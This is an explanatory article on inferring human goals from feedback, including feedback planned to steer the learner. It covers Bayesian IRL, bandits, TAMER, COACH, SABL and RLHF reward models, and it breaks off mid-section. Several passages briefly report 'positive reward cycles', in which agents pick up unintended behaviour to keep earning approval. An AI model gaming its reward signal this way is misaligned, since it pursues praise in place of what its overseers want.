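# Inverse reinforcement learning from human feedback that is planned to steer the agent

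## The learning problem and the tools it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. The usual evidence is a demonstration. For example, a program can infer from a person's driving how much she cares about speed, comfort and the safety of pedestrians. The evidence can also be feedback, meaning the likes, ratings and yes-or-no answers that people give to a system while it learns from them. Someone who knows that a system learns from her feedback can choose an answer for its effect on what the system does next, a complication that mostly doesn't arise with ordinary driving.

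*Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) describes a film recommender that suggests *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* to a woman who does not care for the film. She clicks "like" anyway because she wants more Tolkien-style fantasy and expects the click to bring it. The paper uses the word "steering" for feedback that departs from the true value, which here is her real opinion of the film. The click alone is not enough to determine whether she is giving an opinion or making a request. The recommender would wrongly infer that she enjoyed *The Hobbit* if it treated the click as an opinion, but would correctly infer that she wants Tolkien-style fantasy if it treated the click as a request.

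From here on, the *agent* is the system that acts, receives feedback and learns; many papers call it the learner or the robot. The *human* gives the feedback; many papers call this person the teacher or the user. *Feedback* is any response she gives to the agent, from a click to a choice between two options. The *goal parameter*, written θ, describes what she wants and is unknown to the agent. For a film recommender, θ might be a list of weights for fantasy, thrillers and running time. We assume throughout that the human knows her own θ. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where she doesn't, such as a user who tries several genres before she finds out that she likes thrillers most.

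### Reward, feedback and estimate

The reward, the feedback signal and the estimate are easy to confuse. The reward is what the human cares about, here her enjoyment of the films she ends up watching. The feedback signal is the click. The estimate is the agent's current information about θ, usually a probability for each candidate value. In the *Hobbit* case, the reward from this film is low, the feedback is positive, and the direction in which the estimate changes depends on how the agent interprets the click.

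A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, can learn the wrong behaviour if it treats each click as a unit of reward. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) warn that earlier attempts to do this often produced "positive reward cycles", in which the agent picked up unintended behaviour because it kept earning positive feedback. People do not give praise with the care needed for a reward function that an optimiser will exploit.

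Confusing the reward with the estimate is a subtler mistake. A recommender can wrongly conclude that the woman loved *The Hobbit*, send her more Tolkien-style films as a result, and still leave her happy. The error matters only when somebody uses the estimate for something else, such as training a different recommender. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* that if users adapt to an algorithm, the data they produce under it may not represent how they would behave under another one.

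### Decisions that unfold over time

To infer a goal from choices, the agent needs an account of how goals lead to choices. The standard starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a decision problem in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. It often also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. For example, when someone crosses a park, her state is where she stands, her actions are steps in some direction, and her reward might be a small penalty for every step and a large gain at the far gate. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

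The most useful single quantity is the action value, Q. It measures how good it is to take action a in state s and then to act as well as possible ever after:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. An action with a negative immediate reward can still have the highest Q if it leads to larger rewards later.

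The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the sum runs. A user of a film recommender who considers only the current film has no reason to click "like" if she dislikes it, but she may have a good reason if she considers the next ten recommendations. In Cen and colleagues' model, a strategic user maximises her total enjoyment over T recommendations, and with T = 1 she behaves exactly like a naive user.

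People do not always take the action with the highest value. If the agent assumed that they did, one slip by the human would rule out her true goal for good. The usual remedy is the softmax or Boltzmann choice rule, under which better actions are more probable but none is impossible:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′. The *optimality parameter* β measures how reliably the human picks the best option. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 more than the other. At β = 0 she chooses at random. At β = 1 she takes the better one about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

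Psychologists and economists used this rule long before roboticists did. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan justified it by arguing that if a person settles, on average, for a result within some fixed distance of the best, the softmax is the distribution of choices that makes the fewest further assumptions. They also pointed out that what the robot infers depends heavily on the options included in the denominator. For example, a robot can learn from being switched off because the person could have left it running. The designer must therefore decide which options the person had in mind, and a wrong list can lead to a wrong inference.

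### Running the choice rule backwards

The softmax rule runs from goals to choices, and IRL has to go the other way. Bayes' rule does the inversion:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) · P(θ)

P(θ) is the *prior*, the probability the agent assigns to goal θ before it sees any data. P(data | θ) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a human with goal θ would have behaved as this one did. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all goals add up to one, is the *posterior*. It gives more weight than the prior to goals that make the observed behaviour probable, and less to the rest.

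In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir combined these two pieces in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their likelihood for each observed action is the softmax over Q, and they multiply these likelihoods across all observed steps. They keep a distribution over goals instead of the single best guess because behaviour rarely identifies just one goal. In their four-state example, high rewards at any one of three states would explain the same policy about equally well. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, gives a more extreme example in which the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal and the reward function is consistent with any behaviour.

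*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still combines a Boltzmann likelihood with Bayes' theorem, and focuses on approximating the posterior, which can be calculated exactly only in a few special cases. Much of the computation goes into finding Q. Each candidate goal implies different action values, so in principle the agent must solve the human's decision problem again for every goal it considers.

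Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person they observe is trying to collect reward, and not, for instance, trying random actions to explore. They also assume that her policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time or in response to what happened at earlier steps. This second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of the steps together. It is hard to defend for the film user, because whether she clicks "like" on *The Hobbit* depends on what the recommender has already learned. Once her page is full of fantasy, she has no reason left to click. One solution is to include the agent's learning in her state. This is the idea behind the *teaching MDP*, the human's own decision problem when her actions are pieces of feedback.

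### Bandits and Thompson sampling

Many experiments on planned feedback use a simpler kind of agent, the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler at a slot machine with several levers, or arms, whose payout rates she does not know. In the Bernoulli version, each pull gives either a success or a failure. She has to balance exploiting the arm that looks best against exploring arms that might be better. In a film recommender, the arms are films and a success is a "yes" from the user.

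Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, explain the trade-off with three arms. After pulling arms 1 and 2 about a thousand times each, the agent is nearly sure that arm 1 succeeds 60% of the time and arm 2 succeeds 40% of the time. It has tried arm 3 only a handful of times, so its estimate of 40% for that arm is very uncertain. A greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the best estimate, will probably keep playing arm 1 and never discover whether arm 3 is better.

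Thompson sampling avoids this by having the agent draw a random set of success rates from its posterior each round and play the arm that is best under that draw. The agent then observes the result and updates its posterior. In the example, it picks arm 1 about 82% of the time, arm 3 about 18%, and arm 2 almost never. The agent plays each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given the evidence so far.

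In the film case, a click on one film has to change the agent's estimates for other films. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019), the source of much of the later material, describes each arm by a list of features x and sets the probability of a "yes" to σ(x·θ). The term x·θ is the sum of the features weighted by the goal parameter θ, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1. A "yes" to *The Hobbit* now raises the estimated appeal of every film that shares its features, and Thompson sampling makes those films more likely to come up next. The user can therefore steer the agent if she can roughly predict this response.

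The likelihood σ(x·θ) is also a clear instance of the *passive reading*, in which the answer depends on the item and the goal but not on how the agent learns. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola et al., 2019) places most existing user models at or below this level and contrasts them with models of a user who plans her actions expecting the system to adapt to her.

### One click, two conclusions

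Back to the woman and her click, now with numbers. Suppose the recommender considers only two possibilities and gives them equal prior probability. Either she wants Tolkien-style fantasy but disliked this particular film, or she wants thrillers but happened to enjoy this one. Let "like" be worth 1 more than "dislike" whenever it is the fitting answer and 1 less whenever it is not, and set β = 2. The softmax rule then gives these probabilities of a "like":

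| How the click comes about | Wants fantasy, disliked this film | Wants thrillers, enjoyed this film |
|---|---|---|
| She reports her opinion of the film | 12% | 88% |
| She asks for more films of its kind | 88% | 12% |

After one click, a recommender that uses the opinion row assigns an 88% probability to her wanting thrillers, while one that uses the request row assigns 88% to her wanting fantasy. The click, the prior and β are the same in both calculations. More feedback doesn't help, because the agent cannot discover a mistake in an assumption that it never treats as uncertain. After three such clicks, on three films of the same sort, the opinion reading assigns a probability above 99% to the wrong answer.

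Sometimes the two readings differ only in how much the agent may conclude. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that knows pavement is fine to walk on and wants to find out about grass. A *literal* human acts directly on her goal, so if grass is allowed she is equally likely to take either route. A *pedagogic* human acts to inform the robot, so if grass is allowed she always walks on it. If the robot starts from even odds and sees her take the pavement, it should put the chance that grass is forbidden at two thirds if it assumes a literal human, but should be certain if it assumes a pedagogic one.

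The same dependence shows up when people compare two clips of behaviour, a common way to train agents from human preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note that the training objective is incomplete until somebody chooses a model of how people form preferences. In their example driving task, the driver loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. People should prefer one route if they judge a clip by the reward collected so far, and the other if they judge it by how close the driving comes to the best possible. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adds that inferring rewards from behaviour can be highly brittle when the assumed model of the person is wrong.

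What the agent learns depends largely on how it assumes feedback comes about, and researchers have worked with four such assumptions. The first is that feedback evaluates what the agent has just done, which is how Knox and Stone (2009) treat a trainer's signals of approval and disapproval in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The second is that feedback signals the behaviour the human intends. MacGlashan and colleagues find this idea in several earlier algorithms and revise it, because the feedback they collected also depended on how well the agent was already behaving. The third, proposed by Peltola and colleagues, is that the human plans feedback by looking ahead to the agent's response, as many of the 750 music listeners in Cen and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. The fourth is that the human and the agent are playing a game in which each models the other.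 In Woodward and Wood's *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012), the agent even tracks what the human believes about the agent's own beliefs.

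## Feedback as an evaluation of the current action

Most systems that learn from people treat feedback as an evaluation of what the person has just seen. This assumption fails for the woman who liked *The Hobbit* to get other films recommended, but it is still a sensible default in many settings, and successful recommenders and language models rely on it.

Write x for the item or action in front of the human and y for her response. The passive reading assumes that

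P(y | x, θ, everything else) = P(y | x, θ)

where "everything else" includes her earlier answers, the agent's learning rule and the agent's next move. Peltola and colleagues call someone who answers this way a "naive teacher". The assumption leaves room for mistakes, since the probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It also allows the human to think hard about where an action will lead before she judges it. It only rules out answers that she changes because of what the agent will learn from them.

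The agent can then multiply the probabilities of her answers together, as Bayesian IRL does with observed actions:

P(θ | all answers) ∝ P(θ) · P(y₁ | x₁, θ) · P(y₂ | x₂, θ) · …

The formula leaves out how the agent chooses items, because that choice depends on earlier answers the agent already knows and so adds no information about θ. A film company could therefore combine clicks on this year's recommender with clicks on an older one, in any order, and get the same posterior. It couldn't do this with planned feedback, because a user might say "yes" to the same film as a request to one recommender and as an opinion to the other.

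### Yes or no to a single item

Peltola and colleagues apply the bandit formula σ(x·θ) to a simulated word search, where the human has a target word in mind and the agent asks whether words are relevant to it. A list of numbers represents each word, and comparing two lists gives a similarity of at most 1. The simulated naive teacher says "yes" with probability σ(8 · similarity − 4). This is 98% for the target itself, 50% for a word with similarity 0.5, and under 2% for a word with similarity 0.

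These numbers determine how much the agent learns from each answer. Suppose there are two possible targets, and the agent asks about a word with similarity 0.5 to one and 0 to the other. A "yes" favours the related target by about 28 to 1, but a "no" favours the unrelated one by only about 2 to 1. Since most words in the collection have little to do with the target, most answers are "no", and a passive agent can ask many questions and learn rather little.

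### Approval and disapproval of single actions

TAMER, the framework that Knox and Stone introduced, applies the same idea to an agent that acts in a changing environment. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. Let H(s, a) be the feedback she would give to action a in state s. The agent keeps an estimate of this function, Ĥ, and repeats three steps:

1. It collects the feedback h that has arrived since the last time step.
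2. If h is not zero, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the action it has just taken and adjusts Ĥ to reduce that error.
3. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

This is supervised learning, because the agent fits a function to examples labelled by key presses. The agent skips the update when h is zero, because the trainer may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped giving feedback. It also has to allow for the trainer's slow reactions. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. That is too fast for anyone to judge each action separately, so the agent spreads each signal over what it did between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

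An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, but a TAMER agent considers only the feedback it expects for the next action, because the trainer can already account for the action's later effects in her feedback. In Mountain Car, for example, the car sometimes has to roll backwards, away from the goal. The task's reward is −1 for every step, so an ordinary algorithm learns only later that the move was useful. A trainer who understands the task can approve of the move at once because she knows it helps the car climb later. An agent that added her future approvals to this one would count the same benefit twice. It might also start to act just to collect approval, which is how positive reward cycles arise.

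The trainer's signal H(s, a) plays the role of the action value Q, not the immediate reward R. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) equate H(s, a) with the value of taking action a and then behaving as the trainer wants.

Ignoring later feedback is a design choice, and other versions of TAMER take it into account. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) let the agent plan over future human reward with a discount factor γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. At γ = 0, the agent follows the original rule. At higher values, it treats approval as a comment on one step and works out the consequences itself. In a small grid world where the shortest route took 19 moves, the trainer taught the agent an optimal policy at every value of γ. That trainer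 was one of the paper's authors, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do without knowing the algorithm. All these versions still use the passive reading, which doesn't assume that the trainer considers how the agent will learn from her feedback.

Knox and Stone's trainers knew little that could help them plan their feedback. The researchers told them nothing about the learning algorithm, and at least a quarter of them could not program. They did have two practice runs before the one that counted, which gave them some chance to see how an agent responded to their feedback. The nine who trained Tetris agents had the agents clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but one of these, a genetic algorithm, showed no learning before game 500.

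TAMER also relies on the trainer to direct the agent's exploration. If the agent keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps disapproving until the action's predicted feedback drops below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. She can steer the agent this way without planning anything, just by evaluating each action.

The assumption that H stays the same is a weaker point. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same action earns less approval later. They did not test this, but they recommended learning methods that can follow a changing target. Zhang and colleagues call the feedback TAMER assumes "policy-independent" and contrast it with COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues that assumes feedback depends on the agent's current behavior.

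### Choices between two answers

Scoring an essay or a long piece of behaviour consistently is hard, and saying which of two is better is usually easier. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues in which people watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and said which they preferred. People had to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, applies the same method to written answers.

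The formula behind it is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(human prefers A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

This is the softmax choice rule with two options and β = 1. A *reward model* produces the scores, and its weights, which are adjustable numbers, take the place of θ.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how developers train one. They take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They run it on both answers in a comparison, and then adjust the weights to reduce the loss

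−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Training therefore raises the score of the answer the human chose relative to the other. The developers can then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the probabilities. A comparison can't show that both answers were bad, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct. The formula is passive in the same sense as the bandit's, because the choice depends on the prompt, the two answers and the human's preferences, with no term for what the developers will do with that choice.

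### What the passive reading saves

An agent that treats feedback as an evaluation of its current action doesn't need to model what the human believes about it. To interpret feedback planned to steer it, the agent has to assume how the human thinks it learns, how far ahead she looks and how reliably she plans. Any of these assumptions may be wrong, and in Peltola and colleagues' simulations, an agent that wrongly assumed the human was planning did markedly worse.

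The planning reading also takes much more computation. Under the passive reading, computing the probability of an answer takes one weighted sum and one logistic function. Under the planning reading, the agent needs the human's Q for each answer, which requires following every course the interaction might take. With K items and a horizon of T steps, Peltola and colleagues count K^T courses for each possible answer, or 100 million for 100 words and four steps. They reduce this to eight with an approximation that replaces the possible next words with a weighted average, but in most of their experiments the planning goes only one step ahead.

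The problem is much worse for a language model, because the state of the teaching MDP would include all the model's weights and each transition would include a training run. To interpret a single comparison as a plan, the developers would have to estimate how the finished model would differ if the rater had chosen the other answer. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, is computed from only the two answers' scores. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) use this loss at Meta to train reward models with 70 billion weights for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

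*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier surveys criticize RLHF for overly simple models of people, and it argues for richer forms of feedback than pairwise comparison. But richer feedback does not by itself require the agent to model planning, and it can even make planning less necessary.

### How much room a rater has to steer

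Another argument for the passive reading in RLHF is that the person who compares answers could hardly steer the model even if she wanted to. To steer it, she must care about what it does next and have some idea of how her choice will affect that. Her choice must also have enough influence to justify departing from her actual judgment of the answers.

Much rating work meets none of these conditions. In static annotation, as Nie and colleagues call it, the annotator reads a stored conversation and judges the final response, so she has no conversation of her own to influence. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data company delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. By the time the training team has used a batch, the rater has moved on to other answers, and the team has mixed her choices with other raters'.

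This is a good argument against the kind of foresight in the *Hobbit* example, but a weaker one for thinking that the rater's choice reports her own opinion. The buyer and the data company agree on detailed instructions, and Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow those instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions, the reward model learns the preferences of the company that wrote them. A rater who never sees a future model could also vote against long answers because she wants future models to be brief. That would mislead the reward model only if she thought the long answer in front of her was better.

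The argument weakens when the rater talks to the model herself. Nie and colleagues also use interactive annotation, in which annotators rate the responses after every turn of a live conversation. Lambert notes that when raters give a preference at each turn, the conversation usually continues with the answer they chose, so the choice also affects what comes next. Suppose one reply is accurate but ends the topic, while the other contains a small error but leads towards something the rater wants to explore. She has a reason to pick the reply with the error, and if she does, the reward model will learn that it was better. She can do this without knowing anything about training, because she only has to guess the next turn. Having somebody else do the rating would remove this motive, but Lambert points out that it would make live conversations impractical.

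Faster retraining gives ordinary users more chance to see a system change. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described how it turns user interactions into a training signal and produces a new version of its model every five hours. A programmer might notice a difference between morning and evening, but she would struggle to see any effect of her own behaviour because the signal comes from many users. Pooling signals across users also protects Meta's chat models from any one user's plans to steer them, although Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They made comparisons by trained annotators the main source of reward. They used only two user signals to select training examples: whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes, and whether she gives a thumbs up.

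Repeated grading would give a single expert a better view of how the model responds to her grades. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates the reward model at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred training steps, using new grades for answers from the latest version of the model. The expert grader in these experiments is an AI model, but a human in that role could compare each batch of answers with the last to see how they had changed.

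Some agents learn from feedback by keeping a memory of past tasks, without changing their weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), such an agent can learn from a single bit after each task, which records whether the final state of a database was correct. The bit comes from a check against the right answer, so by design it only evaluates what the agent did and isn't planned to steer it. Outside the experiment, the bit might come from a customer confirming that a problem is resolved, but a customer who hopes for a refund has a reason to say it isn't resolved even when it is.

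The human can steer the agent most when it has a personal memory. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores notes on one user's preferences and revises them when she corrects it. In the paper's example, the agent learns that Kate likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She replies that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and the next time it brings tea. Her feedback affects only her own agent, and she can quickly see the effect.

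The film user clicked "like" on a film she disliked because she had no button for "more fantasy, but not this one". Kate can make such a request in words, so she has less reason to misreport her opinion. She might still exaggerate. If she says "never bring me Coke" to stop the agent from bringing it every evening, the agent may record a dislike that she doesn't have.

Liang and colleagues prove that if Kate's preferences change at most K times and her instructions are otherwise unambiguous, an agent that updates after the first error following each change should make at most K mistakes. The proof assumes that her correction reveals the right action. The agent also cannot distinguish a change of preference from a change of plan. If a user praises fantasy films until her page is full of them and then stops, such an agent would treat this as a change in taste.

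### Four levels of user model

Çelikok and colleagues sort the assumptions that designers make about users into four levels, according to how far the user adapts to the system.

| Level | Assumption about the human | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She follows a fixed model, which the agent does not update as it interacts with her | A simulated user with a known reward function |
| 2 | She reacts passively, and the agent learns a profile of her interests or goals | Bandits; recommenders that compare her with similar users |
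| 3 | She plans, but the system she uses does not adapt | Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations |
| 4 | She plans, and the system adapts to her | Peltola and colleagues' planning teacher |

The σ(x·θ) bandit is at level 2. TAMER and Bradley–Terry reward models also fit best there, because both learn what a person favours without modelling strategy in her feedback. A TAMER trainer may think many steps ahead about the car on the hill, but the agent assumes that she does not think ahead about its learning.

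Two search engines illustrate the difference between levels 3 and 4. If an engine ranks pages by a fixed rule, an experienced user chooses her search terms to get the results she wants, and a level 3 model can infer her goal from those terms. If the engine also learns from her clicks, she may click on a page she doesn't need in order to improve tomorrow's results. To interpret that click, the engine needs a level 4 model of her, which includes her beliefs about how the engine learns. Çelikok and colleagues say that the right level depends on the application, and for an engine with a fixed ranking rule, level 4 would add nothing.

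## Feedback as a signal of the intended behaviour

An agent can also treat feedback as evidence about the policy the human wants it to follow. This *target policy*, π*, gives the right action in every state and replaces the goal parameter θ as the unknown the agent has to infer. The agent doesn't try to collect praise or assume that each action earns a fixed amount of it.

People seem to learn from one another's feedback by treating it as a signal of the intended behaviour. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing this way. If he had only wanted the praise, he would have stopped, just as a forager gives up a path that no longer leads to honey. He took the praise as information about good writing, which was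 still useful after the praise ended.

### Praise that depends on the agent's habits

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action by comparing it with what the agent usually does. They asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. They told each worker beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog then behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but is longer than necessary.

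The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third round, the average rating was +9.8 among people with a bad dog, −18.3 among people with an alright dog and −10.8 among people with a good one. They all rated the same step, so a model like TAMER, which assigns one expected score to each action in each state, cannot explain the difference.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback behaves like the *advantage* of an action, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

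A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the agent's current policy π. V^π(s) is the average of these values over all available actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose a dog at a fork can run through a flowerbed, take a detour or take the direct path, and these are worth 0, 6 and 10 to its owner. The advantage of the detour changes as the dog learns, although the detour itself is always worth 6:

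| Stage of training | How often the dog takes each route | Average value | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Flowerbed 90%, detour 10% | 0.6 | +5.4 |
| Middle | Flowerbed 5%, detour 95% | 5.7 | +0.3 |
| Late | Detour 10%, direct path 90% | 9.6 | −3.6 |

At first, the owner warmly praises the dog for taking the detour. Once the dog takes it nearly every time, she has little reason to react. After the dog has learned the direct path, she scolds it for taking the detour.

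The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the exact formula. An action that the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, so people with an alright dog should have given no feedback, but they scolded it. They may have been comparing the action with both the dog's habits and the ideal route.

### Learning from the advantage

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, adapts a common design in reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH replaces the critic with the human. If φ stands for the adjustable numbers that define the policy, the update after each action is

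φ ← φ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the feedback and α sets the size of the steps. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change φ to make the action more probable. Positive feedback moves φ in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it where it is. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions a larger update, which makes up for how seldom the agent tries them.

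For example, suppose a dog sits with probability σ(φ) and otherwise stands, and φ starts at 0, so the two are equally likely. With α = 1, one "good dog" (f = 1) raises the probability of sitting from 50% to 62%, and a second raises it to 71%. If the owner then stops reacting, the probability stays at 71%. She can therefore praise the dog less as it improves without undoing what it has learned.

A TAMER agent can lose a behaviour after being rewarded for it. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder and to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards for staying still. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so the robot lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still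 until driving forward had the higher estimate. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes that behaviour more likely.

If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) extends the proof to a version that also credits feedback to earlier actions, using a record of recent behaviour that fades with time. The proof works because advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy, so later feedback credited to an earlier action cancels out on average. Both proofs assume that the human knows how the agent currently behaves. In practice she has to estimate this by watching, and she may not give precise amounts of feedback either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) accepts only −1, 0 or 1 as feedback, which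 mainly shows the direction in which the policy should change.

With COACH, the wheeled robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while with TAMER it learned only the three simplest. This is more a demonstration than a test, since the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how the algorithm worked. In one case the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and rewarded it for arriving. The trainer planned this teaching, but COACH doesn't model the plan or estimate π*. It only adjusts its behaviour after each piece of feedback.

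### What silence means

COACH learns nothing from silence, but silence can be informative. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. If an owner only scolds, no reaction means the dog is doing fine.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this into an algorithm called Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL). It assumes that the trainer first decides whether the action matches π*, and that she gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks the action was right, she praises it with probability 1 − μ₊ and otherwise stays silent. If she thinks it was wrong, she punishes it with probability 1 − μ₋ and otherwise stays silent. The probability of silence is then

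P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε) · μ₊ + ε · μ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = ε · μ₊ + (1 − ε) · μ₋

A trainer who makes mistakes 10% of the time and mostly gives praise (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9) stays silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. For a trainer who mostly punishes (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1), the percentages are reversed. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so the agent learns nothing from it.

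A learner that assumes the wrong training strategy can misinterpret a lack of feedback. Suppose a dog has four directions to choose from, all equally likely to be right, and it runs left and gets no reaction. If it assumes the trainer mostly praises, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that left is right from 25% to 7%. If it assumes the trainer mostly punishes, the probability rises to 60%.

A second version, I-SABL, therefore infers the trainer's strategy as well. Explicit praise and punishment soon reveal the right action in some situations. The agent can then check how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions in those situations, and use this pattern to interpret her silence elsewhere. The algorithm alternates between estimating the strategy from its current guess at π* and improving that guess using the estimated strategy.

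Loftin and colleagues tested both versions with people who taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points, and the dog had to learn which way to run. In the first study, where 71 people finished training at least one dog, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. Two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward did so in 17% and 19%. The researchers had set μ₊ and μ₋ to the same value, which made SABL ignore silence, so its advantage came from treating praise and punishment as evidence of which action was correct.

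The second study is better evidence about silence. In it, 26 people finished at least one session. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which used the same fixed settings as before.

People also differ in what they mean by silence. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified 227 sessions from these two studies. In 125 of them, the trainer usually praised right actions and ignored wrong ones, and in 93 the trainer usually praised right actions and punished wrong ones. In six, the trainer usually punished wrong actions and ignored right ones. Many of these volunteers were amateur dog trainers. Among paid workers on Mechanical Turk, who could earn a bonus for training the agent well, about 86% of sessions had frequent praise and punishment, and only 11% relied mainly on praise.

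Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues (2015) told trainers how the agent would interpret their silence. These instructions changed what the trainers meant by silence, so the agent had to change its interpretation to perform well.

SABL uses only the latest action, not the agent's habits, to interpret feedback. If a dog tends to trample flowers and its owner praises it for taking a detour, SABL counts the praise as evidence that she wants the detour. COACH would be less likely to settle on the detour, because it lets her withdraw the praise later and then punish the same action.

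### Two agents and a dog on a path

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked what kind of learner people have in mind when they reward and punish. They compared two. A *reward-maximising* agent treats the feedback as its reward and tries to collect as much as it can:

Q(s_t, a_t) = f_t + max over π of E[ γ · f_(t+1) + γ² · f_(t+2) + … ]

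In each state it takes the action with the highest Q. An *action-signalling* agent treats each piece of feedback as a sign of whether the action was correct, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the target policy:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) · P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) · P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) · …

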